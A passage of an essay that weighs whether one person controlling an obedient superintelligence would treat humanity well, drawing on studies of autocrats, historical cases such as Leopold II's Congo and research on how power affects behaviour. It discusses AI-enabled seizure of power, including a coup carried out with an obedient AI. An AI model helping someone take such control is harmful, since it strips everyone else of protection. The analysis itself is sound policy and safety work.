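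The case that the climb favours callous people therefore seems fairly strong, and the case that it favours sadists is weaker. But callousness and sadism are hard to separate in practice. Lobbestael and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between questionnaire scores for psychopathy and sadism. Taken at face value, this means someone at the 98th percentile for psychopathy would typically be at about the 88th for sadism. A process that selected only for callousness would still bring some sadism with it. The true link may be weaker, because the questionnaires for the two traits sometimes cover the same things.

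### How the route changes the selection

A violent coup probably selects most strongly for ruthlessness. Althaus and Baumann argue that without the rule of law, people reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage. They also list leaders who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, so the selection isn't perfect.

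Conspirators have traditionally needed one another, which gives some protection against the worst of them. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief and one commenter's example of a truly dangerous candidate, made a bid for power after Stalin died, and his colleagues had him arrested and shot. This protection only works if colleagues can tell who is dangerous. Truman thought Stalin "could be depended upon", and Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. The plotter must also need colleagues, and someone who could carry out a coup with an obedient AI would need very few. The argument that cooperation weeds out cruel people is therefore weakest for this kind of coup.

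The head of an AI company would have gone through a milder selection process. The research on business leaders, which applies most directly to this route, suggests only a slight excess of psychopathic people, though Landay and Harms conclude that companies are failing to screen out such men at all. Narcissism may be the bigger concern. *What is malevolence?* describes a kind of narcissist who sincerely believes that they alone can save the world and that they have every right to crush anyone who disagrees. Such a person would be attracted to building superintelligence before somebody worse does. They might have plenty of goodwill and still be very hard to argue with.

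Voters can reject candidates they find repellent, but the findings on whether they do are mixed. To become a sole ruler, an elected leader would also have to turn a temporary office into permanent control of the AI, and many people who could win an election would refuse to do that. A company head whose board and government still expect to have a say would likewise have to take permanent control, and many would refuse.

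Control could also fall to someone by accident, perhaps an engineer who has the right passwords at the right moment. Like the heir to a throne, this person would be much closer to a random draw, so the percentages for the general population would be a better guide. But they would still have to decide whether to keep the power. Someone modest or kind might hand it over or share it within a week, so anyone who remained the sole ruler would be more likely to be a person who liked having power.

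## How have rulers with few checks treated their subjects, and does that record apply?

Nobody has ever been as safe as the owner of an obedient superintelligence would be, or needed other people as little. But hundreds of rulers have governed with few checks, and economists and political scientists have studied the results. They have mostly measured economic growth and killing, because both leave records, though neither is quite a measure of kindness.

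### Growth under autocrats

It's hard to tell whether rulers shape economies or the other way round, because a slump can bring a ruler down and a boom can keep one in office. To get around this, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, which made the timing of the change close to random. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

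Economic growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. The size of the changes implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six) raises annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Leaders mattered most in autocracies without parties or a legislature. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash.

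So it matters a great deal who an unchecked ruler is. But this method can't show whether such rulers are good or bad on the whole, because a dead autocrat's successor is often another autocrat. On average, annual growth rose by only 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, compared economic growth under each autocrat in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 with the average for all countries and years. If autocrats made no difference, about 25 in every 1,000 would look significantly good for growth by chance, and another 25 would look significantly bad. The actual rates were 33 and 68, and only the second is too high to be explained by chance. Even the successful autocrats mostly seem to have inherited their success, since growth was no faster in the five or ten years after they took power than before. Growth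 did fall after the unsuccessful autocrats took power.

Comparing growth under each leader with the world average is probably too harsh on some of the bad ones, whose countries would have grown slowly under anybody. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) shows that average growth during a leader's time in office is such a noisy measure of what the leader contributed that you would make smaller errors by assuming that no leader has any effect. After adjusting for luck and for each country's usual growth, the paper finds a detectable effect, good or bad, for only about 45 of 650 leaders. The largest positive effect was for Seretse Khama of Botswana, who had to win elections to stay in office. Luck may explain many autocrats' reputations for economic genius and some autocrats' reputations for ruin.

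The autocracies in these studies range from party states with rules and committees to countries run by one man and his friends. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates the two. Between 1961 and 2010, democracies grew by an average of 2.4% a year, autocracies with working institutions by 2.31%, and one-man regimes by 1.37%. Over fifty years, a gap of one percentage point compounds to 64% more income. Three of the eight standard ways of classifying regimes show no significant difference between democracies and autocracies as a whole, and where there is a difference, it comes from the one-man regimes.

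Blattman and colleagues trace the gap to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need private investors, so part of the problem would go away. Poor public services are more worrying because they reflect whom the ruler chooses to spend money on.

### Kings chosen by birth

Modern autocrats have usually fought their way up, so their record reflects both the effects of power and the kind of person who gets it. Hereditary monarchs are closer to a random draw, because they inherited their thrones whatever they were like. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* studied 339 of them in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Their families had married relatives for so long that much of the inbreeding came from hidden links far back in the family tree, which nobody could have planned. Carlos II of Spain was the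 son of an uncle and his niece, but was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. Inbreeding tends to lower mental ability, so how capable each monarch would be was partly a matter of chance.

UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research gives ratings for 331 of the monarchs, of whom 120 were clearly capable, 124 clearly incapable and 87 neither. A king one standard deviation more able left his state with about 16% more territory and 14% more people in its cities. Where a parliament limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

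Abler kings also improved law and order and general living conditions. This supports part of Herd's case, since it suggests that incompetence caused much of the misery under bad kings, and an AI would fix that. But abler kings took their extra territory from their neighbours, and a king who wanted his neighbour's towns did them more harm if he was able. A superintelligence would make any ruler far more able without changing the ruler's aims.

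Growth is a flawed measure of benevolence for a similar reason. An autocrat may encourage growth to have more to tax. Rizio and Skali point out that their method counts such a ruler as a success, so they treat their count of good autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones. A kind ruler could also fail to produce growth through bad policy or bad luck. The things unchecked rulers have deliberately done to their subjects are better evidence of whether they mean them harm.

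### When governments kill

The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed as many as 170 million civilians between 1900 and 1987, and thought that power itself was the cause. In his *Statistics of Democide*, a regime's total power was the only significant predictor of how many of its own people it killed, and the killing rose more steeply as power approached the absolute. If that trend continued, we would expect the most killing under a ruler who controlled a superintelligence.

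A later paper, *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, found that civil war predicted the start of genocides, and of mass killings of political opponents, more consistently than concentrated power did. Hoeffler's (2016) review of the statistical studies, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reports that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars. This supports the optimists' case, because nobody could fight a civil war against a ruler with a superintelligence.

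*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) lists 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries since 1820. Mass killing was rarest in the most democratic countries but most common in moderately democratic ones, and in the nineteenth century the more democratic countries did more of it. Most of the recorded massacres of that century were colonial, and the democratic governments of Australia, Canada and the United States killed indigenous people. Some of the pattern may come from poor records, since dictatorships can hide their massacres.

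Limits on what a ruler can do seem to protect people. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* compared parts of democracy and found less mass killing where other institutions could block the ruler's decisions. Wider political participation and more open selection of leaders made no difference. In *To Kill or to Protect*, Colaresi and Carey (2008) studied collapsing states and found that the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on whether institutions constrained the leader. An obedient superintelligence would be stronger than any previous security force, and nothing would constrain the person in charge of it.

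But these studies don't explain why an unconstrained ruler would want to kill anyone. The most common reason seems to be fear. Most dictators who lose power lose it to people in their own army and government, as *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* notes, so dictators have most reason to fear their colleagues. The political scientist Eelco van der Maat argues in *Why Autocrats Kill*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that even genocide is often a weapon against colleagues. When Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing Tutsi civilians in 1994, their main rivals were moderate Hutus in their own government and army. The killing gave the extremists armed militias and forced every local official to take a side. Within two weeks, the extremists had purged the moderates and controlled the whole Hutu state.

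A ruler without rivals would have no use for any of this, but could still have ideological reasons to kill. Kim, in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, found that between 1955 and 2004, leaders who came to power through revolution were more likely than others to start a genocide or a mass killing of opponents. One reason he gives is that they are more committed to transforming society. A superintelligence would make society much easier to transform.

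### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson explained why selfish rulers sometimes treat people decently by comparing rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to keep it, takes less so that people still have a reason to produce.

Suppose people would produce 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax makes them produce one sack less. A 20% tax leaves 80 sacks and gives the ruler 16. An 80% tax leaves 20 sacks and also gives the ruler 16. The ruler does best at 50%, when people produce 50 sacks and the ruler takes 25. A ruler who collects half of everything also has a reason to build roads and catch thieves. If the ruler spends one sack on a road and it raises the harvest by more than two, the ruler comes out ahead, because half of the increase goes to the ruler.

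The stationary bandit theory assumes that the ruler expects a long reign. *No Country for Old Men* studied dictators in 116 countries and found that growth slowed as the dictators' time horizons shortened, for instance as they got older. A ruler who never aged would therefore seem to fit the theory best.

But the theory also requires subjects who are worth taxing. Suppose the ruler's AI produces a million sacks without anyone's help. The ruler can still get at most 25 sacks from the people, or 0.0025% of what the AI produces, so the ruler has no reason to tax them heavily or build them a road.

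Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theory about loyalty, the academic version of the argument in *The Dictator's Handbook*, which Habryka relies on. If a ruler has $100 million to spend on staying in office and needs the support of only 100 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million and ignore everyone else. If he needs ten million voters, the same money comes to only $10 each, so it makes more sense to spend it on schools or clean water that all of them can use. Rulers who need few supporters therefore tend to neglect the public, even if they are no more selfish than anyone else.

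A ruler with an obedient superintelligence needs nobody's support. This ruler differs in kind from a dictator with a tiny coalition, who still has to spend most of the money on generals. A ruler who needs no coalition could spend all of it on the public or none of it, and the theory doesn't predict which.

Secure power therefore removes both the fear that drives a lot of repression and the need for subjects that has kept rulers from treating them even worse. Most historical rulers had both that fear and that need, so we can't infer from their record how a ruler with neither would act. A few cases come closer to separating the two.

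| People under someone's power | Could they threaten those in power? | Did those in power need them? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgians under Leopold II | Yes, through parliament | Yes, for taxes and consent |
| Congolese under Leopold II | Hardly | Yes, as forced labour |
| Native Americans in the 1830s | Less and less | No, but settlers wanted their land |
| Russian serfs | Sometimes, by revolting | Yes, for most of a noble's income |
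| Citizens of Gulf oil states | Somewhat | For loyalty, but hardly for taxes |
| Everyone under a ruler with obedient AI | No | No |

### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, where a constitution and parliament limited his power. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, where he answered to nobody. His agents there took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to make people collect rubber. Many historians estimate that millions of Congolese died, though the exact number is unknown. Leopold gave up the territory only after an international campaign against him.

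Since Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, his character can't explain the difference in how he treated their people. cousin_it, who argued against Herd in their written debate, attributes it to the size of the gap in power, while Herd blames the rubber trade. Both could be right. Racism must have made the abuses in the Congo easier too, as must distance, since Leopold never set foot there.

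Fear explains very little of what happened in the Congo, because the Congolese had no way of overthrowing Leopold and he was in no danger of torture or death if he lost the colony. The case therefore counts against the idea that rulers are cruel mainly because they are afraid, but not against the idea that they are cruel because they are greedy. Leopold spent much of the money from rubber on palaces and monuments, which an AI could have built for him without that income.

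### People whose labour nobody needed

cousin_it has a second example that is closer to the AI case. Leopold needed Congolese labour, but the early United States had little use for Native Americans at all. In 1838 the army began to force the Cherokee off their land in the south-east and march them west, and about 4,000 out of some 16,000 died. Slaveholders who took over such land were meanwhile paying high prices for enslaved workers. That gave them a financial reason to keep those workers alive, and also to keep them enslaved. People whose labour is worthless to those in power are safe from that kind of exploitation, but nobody loses money when they die.

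The American government also had checks on its power, since voters and courts limited what a president could do. The Supreme Court even sided with the Cherokee in 1832. These checks didn't protect the Cherokee, because the voters included the settlers who wanted their land but not the Cherokee themselves.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would have more land than anyone could use, and asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. This seems right but incomplete. The settlers mostly wanted the Cherokee to leave and didn't care whether they lived or died. With a million empty continents to choose from, most settlers would not have bothered with Georgia. But the ruler may care about particular places on Earth, and the people living there would have no way to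 refuse.

It's hard to find cases where a powerful state neither feared people, nor needed them, nor wanted anything they had. India's treatment of the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, may be the best example. The islanders attack most visitors with bows and arrows. India could easily overwhelm them, but it bans people from going near the island, and when the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, it made no serious attempt to punish them. This is encouraging, though India is a democracy and the public would object to a massacre.

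The island's earlier history is less encouraging. In 1880 a British colonial officer, Maurice Portman, landed with an armed party and carried off an elderly couple and four children, mainly because he wanted to study them. Nobody on the island could stop him. The captives soon fell ill, and the couple died. Portman sent the children back with presents. He was curious rather than frightened or greedy, and he doesn't seem to have been especially cruel.

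### Serfs and oil

The Russian nobles in Herd's example of serfdom competed with one another for status and were subject to more powerful nobles. Herd points out that this left them far less secure than an AI's owner would be.

Darya Saltykova is the most notorious exception to Herd's picture of nobles as greedy but rarely sadistic. She was a rich widow who tortured her serfs, mostly women and girls, often because she was unhappy with their housework. A court convicted her in 1768 of killing 38 of them. The killings cost her money, since serfs were valuable property. Officials ignored complaints against her for years, and she stopped only when two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great. There were many thousands of serf owners and few known cases like this one, which supports Herd. But in 1767 Catherine banned serfs from petitioning her against their masters, so many lesser cases may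 have gone unrecorded.

Oil wealth lets some rulers do without their subjects' work or taxes. The Gulf monarchies use it to give citizens free health care, cheap fuel and government jobs. They have treated migrant workers, who do most of the work but have no political influence, much more harshly. In Equatorial Guinea, the family of Teodoro Obiang, president since 1979, has become enormously rich from oil while most people have remained poor. So rulers whose wealth doesn't depend on the public may share it or keep it. But none of these rulers were secure. Gulf kings have had to worry about cousins, neighbours and revolts, and they provide free health care partly to buy loyalty. A ruler with a superintelligence would have the wealth without these threats.

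### Do rulers soften once they are safe?

If Herd is right that security improves people, rulers should become milder as they become safer. Augustus did. When he was a young warlord, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and many senators died. After defeating his last serious rival, he ruled Rome for more than forty years, mostly with restraint. Similarly, Franco's government in Spain executed tens of thousands of people in the years after the civil war and far fewer in later decades.

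Stalin is the obvious counterexample. He had beaten his main rivals by the end of 1929, and his worst crimes came afterwards. In 1937 and 1938 alone, his police shot about 680,000 people. But he was less secure than he looks in hindsight. He expected a major war and saw traitors everywhere, and the senior communists he killed were the people best placed to remove him. Winning the war apparently made him a little less murderous but no less suspicious. Executions fell far below their earlier peak, but the camps held more prisoners than ever, and he seems to have been preparing another purge when he died in 1953.

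The Kims of North Korea don't fit Herd's theory well either, but they were never really safe. Kim Jong Un inherited power in 2011, had his uncle executed in 2013 and almost certainly ordered the murder of his half-brother in 2017. A nervous heir would worry about a powerful uncle and an exiled half-brother. The regime has also imprisoned whole families for one member's offence, which is monstrous but works as a deterrent. We can't infer from this record what a Kim would do once the last possible rival had gone.

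Statistical evidence gives the pessimists some support. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that repression increases as a dictator gathers more personal power. Dictators may repress more because they can, or because taking power from others requires repression, in which case it should die down once there is no more power to take. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a third possibility, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

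Time in office seems to matter less than power. Jones and Olken found that how long a leader had ruled didn't predict how economic growth changed after the leader died, which is some evidence against rulers getting steadily worse. They also cite earlier work finding that property rights improved the longer an autocrat stayed in power. But *Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War* reports that longer-serving leaders were more likely to turn to mass killing when fighting rebels. The paper's explanation is that these leaders had less room to offer rebels a credible deal, which wouldn't apply to a ruler nobody could rebel against.

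### Two rulers with good reputations

Some autocrats deserve much of the praise they get. Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father in 1970 to become sultan of Oman, which then had three schools. He built hundreds more, along with roads and hospitals, and in 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked Oman first in the world for progress in human development since 1970. A rebellion at first gave him a strong reason to buy loyalty, but he defeated it within a few years and kept spending for decades. His father had also received oil money, from 1967, but had spent little of it on the public. Qaboos allowed no political parties and jailed critics, but he seems to have wanted his people to live better.

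Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan in 1972, has an even better reputation. He expanded free schooling and health care and said that happiness mattered more than national income. He also pushed his country to accept an elected parliament, which many of his subjects didn't want. In 2006 he abdicated willingly, which few people with so much power have done.

In the early 1990s, though, his government drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, perhaps a sixth of the population. It acted partly out of fear that they would one day outnumber the Buddhist majority and take over, and partly to preserve the country's culture, with a single national dress and language. A superintelligence would remove the fear, but a ruler who loved a particular way of life might still want everyone to share it. cousin_it worries about this kind of ruler, who means well and uses total power to impose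 a religion or an ideology.

### Security or impunity?

Security differs from impunity, which means that nobody can stop or punish the ruler. An obedient superintelligence would provide both. Herd's predictions rest mostly on security, and cousin_it's mostly on impunity. In the past, people have often had one without the other. Leopold was fairly secure in Belgium but had no impunity there, and he behaved acceptably. Russian nobles had near impunity over their serfs but worried constantly about debt and status, and they behaved badly. Neither case shows how someone with both would behave.

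cousin_it's rule that abuse grows with the gap in power fits Leopold and the Cherokee, but it can't be the whole story. The gap between a parent and a baby is about as large as gaps get, and most parents are kind to their babies. Herd makes a similar point about pets. What seems to matter is the combination of a large gap with a reason to do harm, and affection can outweigh a weak reason. The trouble is that a ruler has no special affection for most of the people on Earth.

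Herd's claim that the worst harms had practical motives also fits most of the record. Very large numbers of people were victims of the pursuit of rubber in the Congo, land in America, unpaid labour in Russia and control in Rwanda, and a ruler with a superintelligence would need none of these. Herd concludes that such a ruler's treatment of people would be "wholly the result of their preferences", and that past rulers therefore tell us little. If so, that includes the good ones, since Qaboos's conduct, like Saltykova's, is evidence of one person's preferences.

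The Nazi programme to kill disabled people is probably the hardest case for Herd. In 1940 and 1941, doctors gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. The patients couldn't threaten anyone, and the regime had no use for their labour. Nazi propagandists complained about the cost of feeding them, an excuse that abundance would have removed. But the people behind the programme also believed that such lives should not exist, whatever they cost. Better information might have changed some minds, since part of the reasoning rested on bad genetics, but not necessarily the mind of someone who simply found disabled people repulsive.

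The record therefore favours Herd if we count victims, because rulers have killed and enslaved far more people out of greed and fear than out of sadism or curiosity. But this doesn't show that the other motives are weak, since past rulers usually had something to lose by acting on them. Saltykova lost a valuable serf each time she killed one, and a king who tormented his subjects for fun risked a revolt. Herd argues that abundance would let a ruler be generous with almost no sacrifice, which is true, but it would also remove most of the reasons to refrain from cruelty. If even one ruler in twenty would like to hurt people and has held back because of the consequences, the historical record would make that ruler look better than they are.

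cousin_it also raises a possibility that has no close precedent. A ruler with plenty to spare might be generous to somebody, but it needn't be us. The ruler could use the AI to create new beings who were more agreeable than existing people, or keep the people they liked and discard the rest. Kings have replaced populations before, by bringing in settlers, but they needed farmers and soldiers and had to take whoever would come.

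## Does holding power make people worse?

We can't tell from history whether power changed rulers like Stalin or just let them do what they had always wanted. People who are inclined to abuse power may also be keener to get it. Psychologists can avoid both problems by assigning power at random. If people who become the boss by luck behave worse than people who don't, their new position must be the cause.

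"Power corrupts" and Herd's "secure power probably purifies" are both claims about how power changes people. But according to the best-known psychological theory of power, some of what looks like change may be a person's existing character becoming visible.

### Freedom to act on impulse

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and less to threats. People with little power have to watch others' moods and think before speaking, because they could be punished for a mistake. As people gain power, they can get more of what they want and fewer others can punish them, so they tend to do what they feel like doing.

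If this is right, power should reveal character. A manager who has always wanted to give her staff Fridays off will do it once she runs the company, and one who has always wanted to shout at them will start shouting. People who behaved similarly as junior employees would behave very differently as bosses. This would support the optimists' case, since they think most people have more goodwill than malice.

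The theory is also consistent with power changing a person's character. Someone who no longer needs to notice how others feel may stop noticing, and a passing temptation can become a habit if they act on it for years and nobody objects. In an early experiment by David Kipnis (1972), students believed they were supervising real workers, but the workers were fictitious. The work was the same for every supervisor, but those who could change the workers' pay thought less of it, and wanted less to do with the workers, than those who could only try to persuade them.

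The evidence for the theory's central claim is mixed. One experiment with 113 people compared two kinds of power, influence over others and freedom from others' influence, and reported that both made people readier to pursue what they wanted. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated the experiment with 295 people and didn't find this effect.

### Leaders who helped themselves

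*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were randomly made leaders over anonymous followers in the same room. They played for points worth cash. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by making the follower lose 180, and some had three followers instead of one.

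About 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option enriched themselves at the follower's expense. The share was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

Much of this result has a simpler explanation than that power corrupts. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain, and someone who wouldn't cheat a stranger for 50 points might do it for 150 without any change in character. The three followers also shared the loss of 60 points, so each lost only 20, and leaders may have felt that they were hardly hurting anyone.

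In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% named the selfish option. Leaders then made 15 decisions. All of them started with one follower, but a randomly chosen group got two more followers after five rounds and the extra option after ten. Among the leaders who had not named the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

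How much leaders could take seems to have mattered more than how many people they controlled. The estimated chance that a leader in the second group would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, a rise that could be luck. It then rose to 39% when they could take much more.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Taking more than people think is fair earns a leader money but causes some discomfort, which power reduces. Suppose a leader could take 50 points, but doing so would bother them as much as losing 60 points. The leader would not take the points. If power halved the discomfort to 30, the leader would take them.

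If power removed all of a ruler's discomfort about harming others, a ruler who already had everything would still have no reason to take people's money. But a ruler who enjoyed humiliating people would no longer have any reason to refrain.

The students were also unusually secure leaders. Nobody could vote them out, punish them or even identify them, and they knew this. Most of them still took the money when the sum was large enough. This counts against Herd's claim that safety brings out the best in people, but not against the claim that abundance would remove the motive, because the students were dividing a limited sum.

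Power might also make people worse by making them think they deserve more. Mead (2018) focused on entitlement, the part of narcissism most closely linked to harmful behaviour. In the experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test, then told half that they would be the boss in a group task and control the rewards. Since everyone had received the same compliment, any difference between the groups had to come from the power. According to *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, high testosterone encouraged this harmful kind of narcissism in people with power.

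Bendahan and colleagues likewise found the largest effect of power in leaders with high testosterone. But in a large group of young adults, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone and how much money people shared with a partner who had no say. Nobody in that study received extra power, so the results don't strictly conflict, but it would be unwise to choose a ruler based on testosterone levels.

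### Do powerful people forget about other points of view?

If you draw a capital E on your own forehead, you can draw it to read correctly to you or to someone facing you. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) found that people who had been thinking about having power were more likely to draw it to read correctly to themselves. In another of the paper's experiments, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then read about a man who has a bad meal at a restaurant a friend recommended and emails the friend that it was "marvelous". Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would notice the sarcasm, even though the friend didn't know the meal was bad.

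The restaurant experiment failed to replicate. The two groups in the original differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, about seventy times as many, and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

The forehead experiment hasn't replicated much better. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated it in person and with American and British participants online. Only the online American group leaned in the expected direction, and the combined results are consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

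The method may be part of the problem. Remembering a summer as a camp counsellor isn't much like holding power, and researchers can't control how people remember it. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out that some people will recall the whole social situation, which exercises the same skill that the next task measures.

Other famous results in this field have also failed to replicate. The 2023 review still cites an experiment in which people who stood in "powerful" poses had more testosterone and took more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with a much larger group and found no effect on testosterone or risk-taking. These experiments give little reason to believe that powerful people lose sight of other points of view, though they may well do so.

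### Does it depend on the person?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found that power had opposite effects on people depending on their moral identity, meaning how much being a moral person matters to their sense of who they are. Students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then each took up to 10 points from a shared pot. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

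Earlier experiments by Serena Chen and colleagues had a similar result. People who mostly thought of relationships as an exchange of favours used power for themselves more than people who felt responsible for others' needs. Both results fit the idea that power reveals character. They also suggest that power can make people who already care about being good behave better, which is close to what Herd expects.

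Bendahan and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find it. They measured leaders' honesty with a questionnaire several weeks before their second experiment. Honest leaders took less at the start, but gaining power made them more selfish at about the same rate as other leaders.

Both findings could be true, since honesty and moral identity are different. If only one is right, it is probably that of Bendahan and colleagues, who used the better method by giving leaders real power over real money. DeCelles and colleagues relied on the same kind of writing task as the failed restaurant experiment, so their result needs a large replication. Until then, it would be risky to assume that good character keeps a ruler from getting worse, though a ruler who starts out good probably has more room to decline.

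### Are rich people less ethical?

Money frees people from depending on others, so psychologists have used the rich as a rough stand-in for the powerful. Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that people of higher social class behaved worse in seven studies. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, the richer participants in those studies more often broke traffic laws, lied in negotiations and cheated to win. In the seventh study, richer and poorer people were about equally ready to behave badly after the researchers prompted them to think about the benefits of greed. That suggests the difference lay in attitudes to greed rather than in money itself.

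At least one of the seven studies has clearly failed to replicate. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) repeated the negotiation study, which originally had 108 participants, as part of a survey of 33,536 people. The original result didn't appear in any of the four countries. In the United States, France and India, people of higher class were slightly *less* willing to deceive.

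In most of the countries, people of higher class did tend to be more narcissistic and feel more entitled. So rich people may be somewhat more likely to think they deserve special treatment without being more likely to lie to get it. That is mildly reassuring about the effect Mead was studying, although answers about an imaginary negotiation can't show what people would do with millions at stake.

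Results on generosity are just as mixed. Cote and House (2015), in *High Economic Inequality Leads Higher Income Individuals to be Less Generous*, gave 1,498 Americans a chance to share something of real value, and found that higher earners were less generous than lower earners in the most unequal states. This would be a bad sign for a world with one ruler, because that world would be extremely unequal. But in 2019, Stefan Schmukle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other large surveys and didn't find it. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (2022) reports research in which people of higher status shared more of their money but less of their time. A ruler could help people without giving up any time, because the AI would do the work.

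### What people do with a windfall

The most encouraging evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment that gave people a lot of money. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity. Half had to post about their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, but the two groups were similarly generous, so people don't seem to have been generous mainly to look good.

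The experiment's conditions were more favourable to generosity than those of everyday life usually are. Big Think reported that participants had volunteered through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, which may attract idealistic people. They had three months to spend the money and couldn't save or invest it. They also had to tell the researchers what they bought, so even the private group knew someone would see their spending. Spending that "benefited others" could include a holiday or a dinner that the participant enjoyed too.

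People may also give away a smaller share as the amount grows. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people decided how much of a lottery prize they would donate if they won. The share fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 and then to €1,000, roughly a month's salary for people their age, and people stopped pledging the whole prize. They still promised about 20% of the €1,000.

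Very rich people are a closer match for a ruler, because they already have more than they can spend on themselves. They also give much less than the windfall participants did. Most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5% of their fortunes, according to *Forbes*. Fewer than one in ten of the world's billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth.

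This is some evidence against Herd's argument that a ruler would be generous because it would require almost no sacrifice. Someone with $50 billion could give away $40 billion and live as before, but few people do. Herd could answer that billionaires still have rivals. Much of their wealth is in shares that give them control of a company, and they may care about their place in the rankings. Some plan to give their money away when they die. The figures also leave out some of the most generous billionaires, because anyone who gives away nearly everything drops off the list, as the duty-free tycoon Chuck Feeney did.

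These explanations probably account for much of the gap. But a ruler could also have plans that would use up any amount of wealth, and might see other people's welfare as a distraction from them. Even then, the amount a ruler gives away matters more to the public than the share. If it were 1% of what a superintelligence could produce, everyone alive might still be rich.

### Does fear make people selfish?

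In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd assumes that threat and competition bring out the worst in people. If so, removing those pressures should improve their behaviour. Insecurity does seem to put powerful people under stress. The 2023 review reports that high power usually goes with a healthy response from the heart and blood vessels, while people in danger of losing their position show an unhealthy one. But this research didn't measure how people behaved.

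Some experiments have found that people under acute stress are less generous, but Bernadette von Dawans and colleagues (2012) found that men who had just done a stressful public-speaking task trusted others more and shared more than men who hadn't. Research on poverty is even less reliable. Batruch and colleagues note that a recent attempt to replicate findings on the psychology of scarcity succeeded for only 22% of them.

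Even a threat as severe as war doesn't reliably make people selfish. Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries in 2016 and found that people who had lived through more violence tended to be more cooperative afterwards. They were cooperative mostly towards their own group, so fear may narrow people's concern for others without reducing it. A ruler who felt safe might then care about a wider circle of people, which would be a weaker but more plausible version of Herd's claim.

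### Heads of government

A few people have held great power for years, and two doctors have argued that it made some of them ill. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained in medicine, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson called the condition "hubris syndrome" in 2009. They list 14 symptoms, many of which also belong to narcissistic personality disorder, such as contempt for other people's advice. Five are peculiar to the syndrome:

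- treating one's own interests as identical to the nation's
- speaking of oneself as "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
- being restless and reckless
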